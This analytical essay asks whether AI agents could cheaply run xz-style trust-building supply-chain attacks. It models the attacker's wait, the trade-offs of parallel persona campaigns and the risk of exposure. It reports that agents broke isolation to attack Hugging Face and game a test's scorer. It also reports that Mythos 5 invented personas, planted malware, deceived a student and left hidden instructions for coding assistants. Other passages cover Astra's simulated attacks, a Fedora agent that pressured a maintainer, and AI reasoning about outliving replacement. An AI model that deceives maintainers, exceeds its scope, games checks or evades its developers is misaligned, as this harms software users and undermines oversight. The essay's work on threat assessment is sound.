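Human teams also lose people. A programmer who has played a persona for a year may get bored, become careless or change jobs, and the replacement has to learn what the persona has told everyone. An AI attacker can face turnover too, because companies withdraw old models. A group that runs its persona through a commercial model may have to switch models halfway, and the new one may write differently. With good notes, this would probably be a minor problem.

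How much an attacker prefers early rewards depends on what it wants and what might happen to it in the meantime. An intelligence officer with a secure budget can wait even when he is tired.

Criminal gangs hurry partly because they have to pay wages, so cheap labour can also let them wait longer. A gang could live off its other attacks while an AI kept the persona going. AI might therefore open the slow route to groups that can't afford it today.

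### Other people's clocks

Faster labour shortens an operation only where the attacker's own work sets the pace. For much of the xz operation, it didn't.

| Stage of the xz operation | Days | What mainly set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| First patch to first merged commit | 101 | Collin's time for reviewing patches |
| First merged commit to visible commit access | 326 | Collin's trust |
| Commit access to first release | 78 | The handover and the release schedule |
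| First release to first backdoored release | 343 | The attacker, and perhaps the distributions' release dates |

On 29 June 2022 Collin wrote that a change of maintainership was already in progress, but that "things happen in small steps". He took another four months to add Jia Tan to the project's GitHub organisation, according to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. This step gave no special access but had to come first. The persona visibly used commit access two months later and gained control of the project's web page only in January 2024. More patches would probably not have sped this up much, because Collin had already decided to share the work.

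Faster programming, however, might have removed the last 343 days and cut the operation to about 1.4 years. The attacker would still have had to wait for distributions such as Debian to publish stable versions, which more computing power would not speed up.

Waiting also brought the persona more authority. On 20 March 2024, nine days before Freund's public warning, Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a joint maintainer of the xz code in the kernel, the core of Linux. According to the timeline, the role would have been useful for later attacks. An attacker who strikes early gives up such opportunities.

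### A formula for the wait

A simple formula combines these considerations:

value = p × B × e^(−(r + h)T) − C

- B is the benefit of the access when it arrives, in money or whatever else the attacker values.
- p is the chance that the operation works, provided nothing closes the path first.
- T is the time from start to payoff, in years.
- C is the cost, including labour.
- r is urgency, the yearly rate at which a delayed benefit loses its worth to the attacker.
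- h is hazard, the yearly rate at which the path closes or somebody exposes it, as the libsystemd change nearly closed the path for xz.

The exponential term, in which e is about 2.718, shrinks by the same proportion with each year of waiting. With h at 0.2, the path has an 18% chance of closing in any one year and a 37% chance of closing within 2.3 years.

The table gives the share of p × B that remains after the wait when h is 0.2. The rates and the one-month shortcut are illustrative. The two longer times come from a single case.

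| Time to payoff | No urgency (r = 0) | Low urgency (r = 0.1) | High urgency (r = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, a quick shortcut | 98% | 98% | 90% |
| 1.4 years, xz without its last stage | 76% | 66% | 19% |
| 2.3 years, xz as it happened | 63% | 50% | 6% |

Even an attacker with no urgency keeps only 63% of the value on the xz schedule, because other people change the software in the meantime. Cutting the operation to 1.4 years triples the remaining value for an attacker with high urgency, but raises it by only about a third for one with low urgency.

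Leaving costs aside, the slow route is as attractive as the one-month shortcut only if its expected benefit (p × B) is about twice as large when urgency is low, or about 14 times as large when urgency is high.

Cheap labour lowers C, the cost of the operation. Suppose C is $500,000 and p, the chance of success, is 0.2. The operation breaks even if the benefit is worth about $5 million at low urgency, or about $40 million at high urgency. If AI cuts the cost to $50,000, both thresholds fall tenfold. A slow operation could then be worth running even for an attacker in a hurry, but it might not be the best choice, because the same AI also makes shortcuts and searches for flaws cheaper.

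The formula assumes a constant hazard, but a persona has little to hide while its contributions are honest, and the risk of exposure presumably jumps once the malicious code is public. The formula also treats B as fixed, though a longer wait might bring wider access.

### Hours of task, years of operation

The formula assumes that the attacker can keep the operation going, which is uncertain for an AI. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR uses mainly software tasks and times skilled professionals on most of them. It has the AI attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the AI's success to the human time.

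The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can act alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR also wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems.

Many of Jia Tan's roughly 450 commits were small, separate jobs, but to make them add up to an operation, somebody had to remember what the persona had said, judge how far Collin trusted it and decide when to ask for more. At 2,000 working hours a year, the estimated labour comes to between 2,400 and 7,000 hours. METR said in a May 2026 notice that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, and the estimate is 150 to 440 times that. This comparison exaggerates the gap, though, because much of the work could be split up.

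The 16-hour limit also reflected METR's tasks, and not necessarily what the models could do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented newer METR results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. The models were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful. The same weakness may apply to judging a stranger's trust, because that is also hard to score automatically.

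Simply extrapolating from hours to years would be unsafe. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Whether going from a week to a year is easy or hard remains unknown.

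Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons overstate what AI does in practice. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and winning over a maintainer is a messy task.

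An AI that never tires can keep retrying, but this helps with only some tasks. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the tasks where results were mixed.

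An attacker also can't retry after some mistakes. If a persona has 450 exchanges with a project, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the persona has only about a 1% chance of getting through them all. If the risk per exchange is 0.1%, that chance rises to about 64%. These numbers are invented, and METR doesn't report horizons at 99% reliability, partly because that would take many more tasks. Ordinary errors may be forgivable, though. Collin had to clean up a good deal of Jia Tan's code, and apparently none of it had made him suspicious.

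A human group can compensate for an AI's weaknesses by making the few delicate decisions itself, but an AI working secretly for its own ends would have to get those decisions right on its own.

### Organisations that already wait

State intelligence services were able to wait years well before AI could help them. Mandiant describes four suspected espionage campaigns in which intruders kept access to some victims' networks for several years. UNC6201, a group with suspected links to China, stayed in networks for more than 390 days on average. UNC5807, also linked to China, concentrates on telecoms networks and has probably been active since 2020. A suspected Iranian group, UNC1549, targeted aerospace and defence companies, often through suppliers with weaker defences. The fourth group, which Mandiant does not name, removed evidence of its activity and went undetected for several years.

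A minority of known intrusions last more than a year. In Mandiant's 2025 data, 5.8% had lasted between one and five years, down from 18% in 2018, and 0.2% had lasted more than five. Defenders may be getting better at ending long intrusions, but neither year's figures include intrusions that nobody has found.

Unlike Jia Tan, an intruder inside a network can start collecting information almost immediately. If access yields a benefit b every year from the first day, its expected value over T years is b(1 − e^(−(r + h)T))/(r + h). With T at 2.3 years and h at 0.2, that is 72% of the total benefit bT at low urgency and 34% at high urgency. A single reward at the end would keep 50% and 6% of its value. So even an attacker in a hurry can sensibly stay inside a network for years, but it has much less reason to spend years trying to get in.

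A quiet foothold on a router also needs little attention, whereas maintaining a persona takes steady work. For a state, cheap AI labour would therefore mainly reduce the cost of waiting that requires such work.

### Haste and continuity in an AI with its own aims

An AI pursuing its own aims also runs the risk that its developers replace it or catch it before the payoff. The formula adds r and h, so either can include this risk. An r of 1.0 fits an AI that expects, on average, one more year in which the payoff would be useful to it. If the average is nine months, the gap between the two models in Redwood Research's fictional scenario, r is about 1.33 and an attack on the xz schedule retains only 3% of its value.

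Stronger models may also be arriving faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, reports on METR's study of internal data at Anthropic. METR concluded that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If a doubled pace halved the time before a stronger model made an older one irrelevant, an r of 1.0 would become 2.0, and less than 1% of the value would remain. But a company can keep an older model in service after building a better one, so faster progress need not shorten a model's life proportionally.

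Replacement matters less if later models have the same goals. Suppose developers replace a model m times a year on average, and each replacement preserves a share s of the original model's goals. The urgency due to replacement is m(1 − s). With one replacement a year and s at 0.8, r is 0.2, and 40% of the value remains after the xz schedule instead of 6%.

Redwood Research considers three ways an AI's aims might carry over to its successor and finds none of them dependable. Similar training might produce similar aims by default, but developers could vary the training deliberately, and an AI that cares about itself gains nothing from a successor that is also self-interested. A later model might reward an earlier one for its help, but the two can't make an agreement in advance. The earlier model might also try to shape its successor's training in secret, but it would have to do what its own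 developers had failed to do, with less feedback and without anyone noticing.

A comment under *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* describes a tabletop exercise in which misaligned AIs refused to build far more capable successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them. People appear to have played the AIs, so the exercise is weak evidence of how a real model would behave, but it illustrates why an AI might see its successor as a threat.

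To take over the operation, even a successor with the same aims would need to know the plan existed and have the persona's passwords and history. The earlier model would have to leave all of this somewhere the successor would find it and the developers wouldn't.

An AI could have a reason to wait even without a like-minded successor, because somebody might run it again later if its developers store retired models instead of deleting them. Redwood Research also proposes donating money to a foundation that acts for such an AI, in return for the AI's cooperation. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal, so the offer would suit an AI that can wait. An AI in a hurry would find the deal less attractive, but it would also gain little from an invented contributor. If it thought the attempt worth the risk, it could get access within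 days through a stolen publishing token or an unpatched server.

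## What does running many operations at once add, and what does it risk?

An attacker who doubts that any one maintainer will trust its persona can approach a hundred maintainers instead. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. One success in a widely used project may be enough to give the attacker broad access.

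People with enough money could always have tried running many operations at once. A hundred operations like the xz one would cost an estimated $12 million to $90 million and take 120 to 350 person-years. A large intelligence service could afford that but might struggle to find and manage the staff, a problem that AI labour would largely remove.

However, the 87% figure assumes that a failed attempt has no effect on the others, which is unlikely.

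### When one failure exposes the rest

Suppose each attempt also has a 5% chance of exposing the whole campaign. The chance that none of the 100 does so is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If any exposure ruins everything, the campaign succeeds only when at least one attempt works and none gives the others away:

chance of success = (1 − q)^n × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

Here n is the number of attempts, p is the chance that each one works, and q is the chance that each one exposes the campaign. The table sets p at 2%.

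| Attempts | No shared exposure (q = 0) | q = 0.5% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1.9% |
| 16 | 28% | 25% | 12% |
| 100 | 87% | 53% | 0.5% |

The best number of attempts is 16 when q is 5% and about 80 when q is 0.5%. When q is 5%, a hundred attempts do worse than one.

These rates are invented, and the formula probably understates the attacker's chances. It assumes that the discovery of one persona always leads to the rest. If each attempt could expose only itself, a hundred attempts would have about an 85% chance of at least one success. The formula also treats the risks at different projects as independent. If one model plays every persona, the risk may depend mainly on whether anyone can recognise that model's work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody can, and that otherwise each attempt carries a 10% risk of exposure. The average risk per attempt is still 5%, but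 the whole campaign escapes exposure about half the time.

Successes can also be linked, which hurts the attacker. The 2% may combine a one-in-five chance that the method works at all with a one-in-ten chance that, if it does, it works on a given project. A hundred attempts would then produce at least one success only about 20% of the time, because they would all fail if the method didn't work.

### What the attempts have in common

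Attempts by one attacker are likely to share a language model, computers and working habits. The model may repeat the same phrases and mistakes under every identity. In the xz case, Securelist spotted shared errors in messages from only three identities, and a hundred would give investigators far more text to compare.

The projects are also connected through their maintainers, many of whom look after several packages, belong to the same foundations and read the same security news. A warning can therefore reach projects that the attacker has approached under different names.

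In April 2024, within weeks of Freund's discovery of the xz backdoor, Robin Bender Ginn and Omkhar Arasaratnam warned in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* that xz might not be an isolated case. Bender Ginn ran the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts 35 JavaScript projects, and Arasaratnam managed the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry initiative.

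A council at OpenJS received a series of emails with similar messages, under different names but with overlapping GitHub-linked email addresses. The senders urged the foundation to update a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities, but gave no specifics. They wanted to become maintainers of the project, though they had had little involvement in it. OpenJS gave none of them privileged access. Its team recognised a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects that it did not host, and told CISA.

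An attack on a compression tool had changed what JavaScript maintainers were looking for. The alert gave maintainers everywhere a list of warning signs, including strangers who persistently seek authority, endorsements from other unknown accounts, and false urgency.

Nobody has shown that these emails came from the people behind Jia Tan, or even that they were part of an attack. It is also unclear how far xz inspired them. In DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor*, a set of interviews with open-source security experts, Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council bets that similar methods came to light because xz had drawn analysts' attention to them, rather than because it had inspired imitators. If he is right, the discovery of one operation helped expose others that might have gone unnoticed. Christopher Robinson, who chaired OpenSSF's technical advisory council, predicts in the same piece that this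 pattern "will be much less successful in the future".

The approach to OpenJS was also much cruder than the xz operation. Jia Tan contributed for months before anyone suggested sharing control, whereas the people who wrote to OpenJS asked for authority with hardly any record of contributing. The alert is good evidence that similar messages and overlapping accounts expose related attempts, and that one discovery alerts other projects, but it is weaker evidence that such a warning would stop a persona that had submitted useful patches for two years.

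Still, a public alert makes it harder for an attacker to protect a campaign by keeping its operations separate. Even if investigators can't link the other personas to the one they caught, maintainers who read the news may become slower to trust newcomers, which would lower every persona's chance of success at once.

### How many projects are worth the effort?

A campaign of a hundred attempts needs a hundred projects worth corrupting. Registries hold millions of packages, but most have few users. The Linux Foundation (2022) says that Census II, its study with Harvard researchers, identified more than one thousand of the libraries that applications use most.

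Other counts give similar results. *Showing our work* (2026), a blog post by one of the people who run ecosyste.ms, an index of more than 14 million packages, discusses a model of the Python ecosystem by Alexandros Tsakpinis and two colleagues. The model estimates how much a change in the maintenance of each package would affect the packages that depend on it. Of the 718,750 packages modelled, 730, or about 0.1%, accounted for 80% of the possible effect. Ecosyste.ms used a different method to list 523 critical Python packages, 333 of which are among the 730. A package that many others depend on would give an attacker wider reach, though neither list measures how useful a package would be to an attacker.

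*Weekend at Bernie's* (2026), from the same blog, counts 8,606 critical packages across 16 package managers. They come from 5,874 code repositories, and the repository count is more useful here because one persona could work on several packages in the same repository.

Not all of these would suit an attacker who has to earn trust. In 12.1% of the repositories, the owner had archived the project or nobody with authority had responded to anything in the past year, so there may be no one to win over. In another 18.9%, nobody had filed a report or a patch, so it's unknown whether anyone would answer. That leaves about 4,050 with a maintainer who has recently been active. Many heavily used packages are also tiny and finished, which leaves a newcomer little to contribute.

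These lists also miss some important software. In *Now available*, which announces the successor study Census III, co-author Wheeler (2024) warns that the study necessarily undercounts system packages (the xz library is one) because it looks at what applications contain.

The supply of critical projects is therefore limited, but it is large enough for a campaign of a hundred personas. At a 2% success rate, one attempt on each of the 4,050 repositories would produce about 80 successes. Crowding is a bigger problem for the attacker. A hundred personas would cover about one repository in 40, but a thousand would cover one in four, and maintainers who work on several projects would begin to meet more than one persona. Defenders can use the same counts to decide where to focus.

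### Private searches and public personas

Searching for flaws avoids most of these problems. An attacker can copy open-source code to its own machines and have a thousand AI agents examine it there. A failed search leaves no messages for anyone to compare and doesn't alert other projects. The attacker can also search the same program again with a better model, whereas a maintainer who has rejected one suspicious newcomer will probably be warier of the next.

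This is probably the best reason to think that parallelism favours zero-days. A persona has to work in public from its first patch, so each additional persona adds to the risk of exposure. For a private search, q is close to zero, so an attacker can increase the number of attempts almost freely.

The private route also reaches projects with no active maintainer, where a persona would have nobody to persuade. According to *Weekend at Bernie's*, abandoned packages used to be somewhat protected because nobody bothered to examine them, but pointing a model at one now costs almost nothing. A flaw in such a project may also stay open for a long time. The critical set already has 110 published security advisories with no patched version available.

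This argument has limits, because although an attacker can search for flaws in private, any victim of the break-ins that follow may expose the flaw. Parallel break-ins therefore share a risk too, but by the time the flaw is exposed, the attacker has usually gained something. Cl0p's Oracle campaign reached dozens of organisations before the first emergency patch, whereas an attacker gains nothing from a persona that is exposed before the attack.

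A thousand searches by copies of one model are not independent, because the copies may keep finding the same flaws and overlooking the same ones. Extra searches still do the attacker little harm, but they help less than a simple formula that assumes independence would predict.

Corrupting a software project still has the advantage of reaching many machines through one target, but parallelism weakens that advantage. An AI that can run thousands of break-ins at once has less need than a small human group for a way to reach thousands of machines without attacking each one.

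The argument is convincing for the trust-building route but less so for shortcuts, because an attacker can watch thousands of projects for a leaked key without revealing itself until it uses one. Parallelism therefore favours methods that keep the attacker hidden until the final step, which include some supply-chain attacks.

### Thirty targets at once

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that attempted many break-ins in parallel. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, which is about one attempt in seven if a handful means four or five.

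Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It worked on several targets at once and kept their details separate. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it.

This arrangement lets one person supervise many more operations. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Someone who did nothing but approve such work could oversee between 6 and 120 jobs at a time. The practical limit was probably nearer the bottom of that range, because people had to check Claude's findings, which it often exaggerated and sometimes made up. An operator can tell at once if a stolen password doesn't work, but would find it much harder to check a persona's claim that a maintainer is ready to share control.

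The intrusions also shared a weakness because they all relied on a model that Anthropic could monitor. The sustained activity eventually led to detection, and over the next ten days Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Although the operation kept the targets' details separate, Anthropic could still connect them. An attacker that ran its own model would not face this particular risk.

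### When agents work together

An incident in July 2026 involved far more agents and no human plan for an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, describes the break-in and is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

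OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been mainly looking for clues to how the test was scored so they could cheat.

The agents could change direction together quickly. Early on 11 July, one of them found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another confirmed it. The share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Some agents assigned work to others, and many specialised. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time.

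Some of this progress depended on agents running experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test but would teach the others something. A human attacker running many operations could likewise sacrifice a few to improve the rest. FastCode had predicted in 2025 that attackers would carry lessons from one campaign to another, and these agents did something similar within days.

The agents also had trouble working together. They duplicated one another's work and sometimes ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name. Such mistakes may only waste time in a break-in, but on a public mailing list they could expose an attacker's fake personas.

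About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, which may help explain why they followed one another so readily. They also all accepted the same serious mistake, so having a thousand of them gave little protection against it. They concluded from a paper about the test that a scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they put much of their work into defeating that check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

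But the agents did not all behave alike. A LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, quotes a passage about one that declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

The volume of activity had attracted attention even before the attack. On 4 July, agents' use of OpenAI's internal package repository caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. Two days later, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the agents' messages. But agents were communicating again by 8 July, partly because OpenAI had resumed the tests with a new round. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out all the remaining agents at once.

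Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI to read the records, and they warn that the AI may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The attack also took days and did not depend on earning a stranger's trust over months, so it is better evidence about running many break-ins at once than about maintaining many personas at once.

The records would endanger anyone running a hundred personas. The investigators could trace nearly every message they checked to the agent that wrote it by matching messages to transcripts. If personas shared what they learned, an investigator who found those exchanges could identify the whole group. Keeping the personas from exchanging information would avoid leaving that trail, but would also prevent them from learning from one another's mistakes.

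## Can AI agents run contributor personas that people trust?

The best-documented attempt by an AI agent to win over a maintainer with invented identities lasted less than two days in July 2026. Nobody had told the agent to do it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could break into simulated networks. One agent concluded that the way in was through a real open-source project that had no connection to the test.

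### The July 2026 incident

In the exercise described in AISI's *Incident Report*, each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a cyber range, a simulated network built for hacking practice. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Sol was making attack tools reachable from the public internet, so its actions have little bearing on personas.

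The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, an article for the security firm Socket. The agent, running on Mythos 5, searched the internet for terms connected with the fictional network, and chance matches led it to two developers and a public code repository. It wrongly concluded that the simulated network would automatically install updates from this repository, so a corrupted release would let it in.

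The agent then studied the developers, collected their email addresses and opened several accounts under false names. It used one account to submit a bug fix containing hidden malware. It also sent the developers five file transfers from invented senders. Two carried malware, and the other three urged the maintainer to merge the change and publish a release. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the transfers. The agent left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants so that one might run its code even if the maintainer did not.

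This resembles the xz operation in outline, with a helpful stranger, a useful patch and supporting voices. But the out-of-bounds activity began on 25 July and AISI stopped it on 28 July, so the accounts were at most a few days old. The people behind Jia Tan prepared for about 590 times as long as this run lasted.

### How the attempt failed

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the proposed change would install malware, according to SC Media, citing Reuters. The agent answered him publicly, altered the code, claimed that the harmful part was an accidental leftover from private testing, and kept asking the maintainer to merge the change. iTnews reports that the supposedly corrected version contained a new variant of the malware.

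A second account, run by the same agent, then joined the discussion, posing as an ordinary user of the project who had reviewed the change and found it helpful. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI. He told Reuters that the two accounts' replies made him begin to doubt his own conclusion.

Gooding ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with some help from Claude, and found that he had been right. He reports that the test briefly let the agent run commands inside that environment, but that the agent got no further and took no credentials. The maintainer closed the request on security grounds. The agent had considered starting again under a new identity.

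Demir was right from the start, but two invented people still shook his confidence. He recovered because he could run the code and watch what it did, a test that didn't depend on whom he believed. The malware was also fairly easy to recognise once somebody looked, whereas the xz backdoor was far better hidden and came from a trusted maintainer.

The agent never acquired that kind of standing. It persisted, answered objections, and changed its story when the first one failed, but it was asking a maintainer to accept a stranger's code on another stranger's word. In the xz case, the accounts that pressured Collin were speaking up for someone who had been sending patches for almost six months.

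AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. That fairly describes what happened on this project, but a single failed attempt is consistent with a success rate of either 1% or 50%.

### How unusual were the conditions?

AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The runs had no monitoring that could stop an action as it happened. OpenAI notes in its account of the tests that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

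Some tasks were also faulty. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, an error in the instructions put the intended first target out of bounds, so the agent believed that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but says this cannot be the whole explanation because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

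The programmer Simon Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this set-up attacked real targets. He is probably right, because an agent with hacking tools, an internet connection and no filter is likely to hack something eventually. It is less obvious that such an agent would invent people and use them to argue with a student. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Gooding, the institute had never seen unprompted deception of this severity aimed at a real person.

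AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. In August it said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), says the institute was sharing transcripts with METR for this purpose, so the review was under way as of October 2026.

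These conditions matter a good deal for whether an AI would do this of its own accord, but less for a human group that wants to run personas with AI. Such a group would give its agents internet access, look for a model without effective filters, and order the agents to deceive people. For that attacker, the incident roughly shows what an agent could do in a day and a half without help.

### What the agent believed about its target

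An agent that cultivates a maintainer has to understand who that person is. Mythos 5 got this badly wrong. iTnews reports that it reasoned at one point that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it still treated the developers as characters in the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how firmly it held this view. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, using a simulator to respond to its actions so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

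After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification that models gave, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model adopts whatever view lets it continue.

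If they are right, the errors don't show that the model is unable to judge people, since it judged the maintainer correctly when asked directly. But its judgement failed during the work, when a persona needs it. The model was also wrong about the project. If the maintainer had merged the code, the malware could have reached real users without getting the agent any closer to the data it was looking for. A two-year operation based on a mistake like that would waste a great deal of work.

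Models differ in how readily they do this, though the size of the difference is disputed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same run. According to Kumari's summary in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. In AISI's replays, six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. The two sets of replays may have started from different points and used different models.

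A human attacker could choose a willing model. But an AI hiding its own aims from its developers would likely be caught early if it tended to attack whenever a task got hard.

### Simulated maintainers

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, behaved similarly in simulation, and some of its methods were closer to those used on xz. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's test. In each of 100 scenarios, the agent had so far failed to solve a hacking challenge, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. AISI ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns and the classifiers again switched off. Other AI models simulated everything the agent interacted with, including the maintainers.

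Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the test in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the figures as 29.2% and 6.3% and describes these as completed attacks, but AISI's category also includes attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked.

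Astra sometimes sent harmless contributions before the malicious one, following the trust-building route within a single session. After a refusal, it retried under new names. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports that it used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, much as Mythos 5 had argued with Demir. Many runs stalled because the model failed to open an account, so Souly and colleagues treat their percentages as lower bounds.

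Astra acted against outside targets far less often when its instructions were clearer. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most violations in early testing, it did so in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 after the researchers added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that an earlier round of the same institute's testing found the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not address internet use and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it. The two rounds differ in their details, so the 12% from the earlier round and the 29% from the later one are not a trend.

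| Test | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 runs, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | Runs with any unsanctioned action |
| July 2026 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | Runs with any unsanctioned action |
| Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 | 83% | Replays in which the model began the attack |
| September simulation, GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | Runs that reached an attempt to deliver malicious code |
| September simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | Runs that reached an attempt to deliver malicious code |
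| September simulation, GPT-6 Astra, scope made explicit | 4 of 49 | Runs with actions against outside targets, in ten selected scenarios |

Every row measures what a model attempted, not whether a person believed it. The simulation couldn't test that because the maintainers were AI models too, and they may respond to a helpful stranger quite differently from a tired volunteer. Astra also often noticed signs that it was in a simulation. Souly and colleagues think this may have driven some of its behaviour, and a model that believes nobody will get hurt may be bolder than on a real project. They still consider the behaviour concerning, partly because other models have declared real environments to be simulated, as Mythos 5 did in July.

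### A maintainer who gave in

Agents have also worked on open-source projects outside of tests. In February 2026, Socket reported that an agent called Kai Gritun was trying to get its contributions merged. Jia Tan began the same way, but every honest newcomer does too, so this alone doesn't show malicious intent.

Three months later, on 27 May, Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality assurance team wrote to a contributor, copying the project's mailing list. He said the contributor seemed to be using an AI agent to deal with bug reports, with erratic results. The account had assigned itself dozens of bugs that it had no power to fix in Fedora. It had closed reports too early, or with comments that merely repeated what the reporter had said. In one comment, it confidently recommended a difficult and potentially problematic step to a user.

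In the most relevant case on Williamson's list, the agent proposed an incorrect fix for Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying with generated justifications, which Williamson says "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

The Anaconda team later reversed that change, but version 45.5 had already included two related ones, according to *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* (Rudra, 2026), an article on the Linux site It's FOSS. The agent had also submitted changes to several other projects, some of which accepted them. Fedora removed the account's group privileges and cleaned up.

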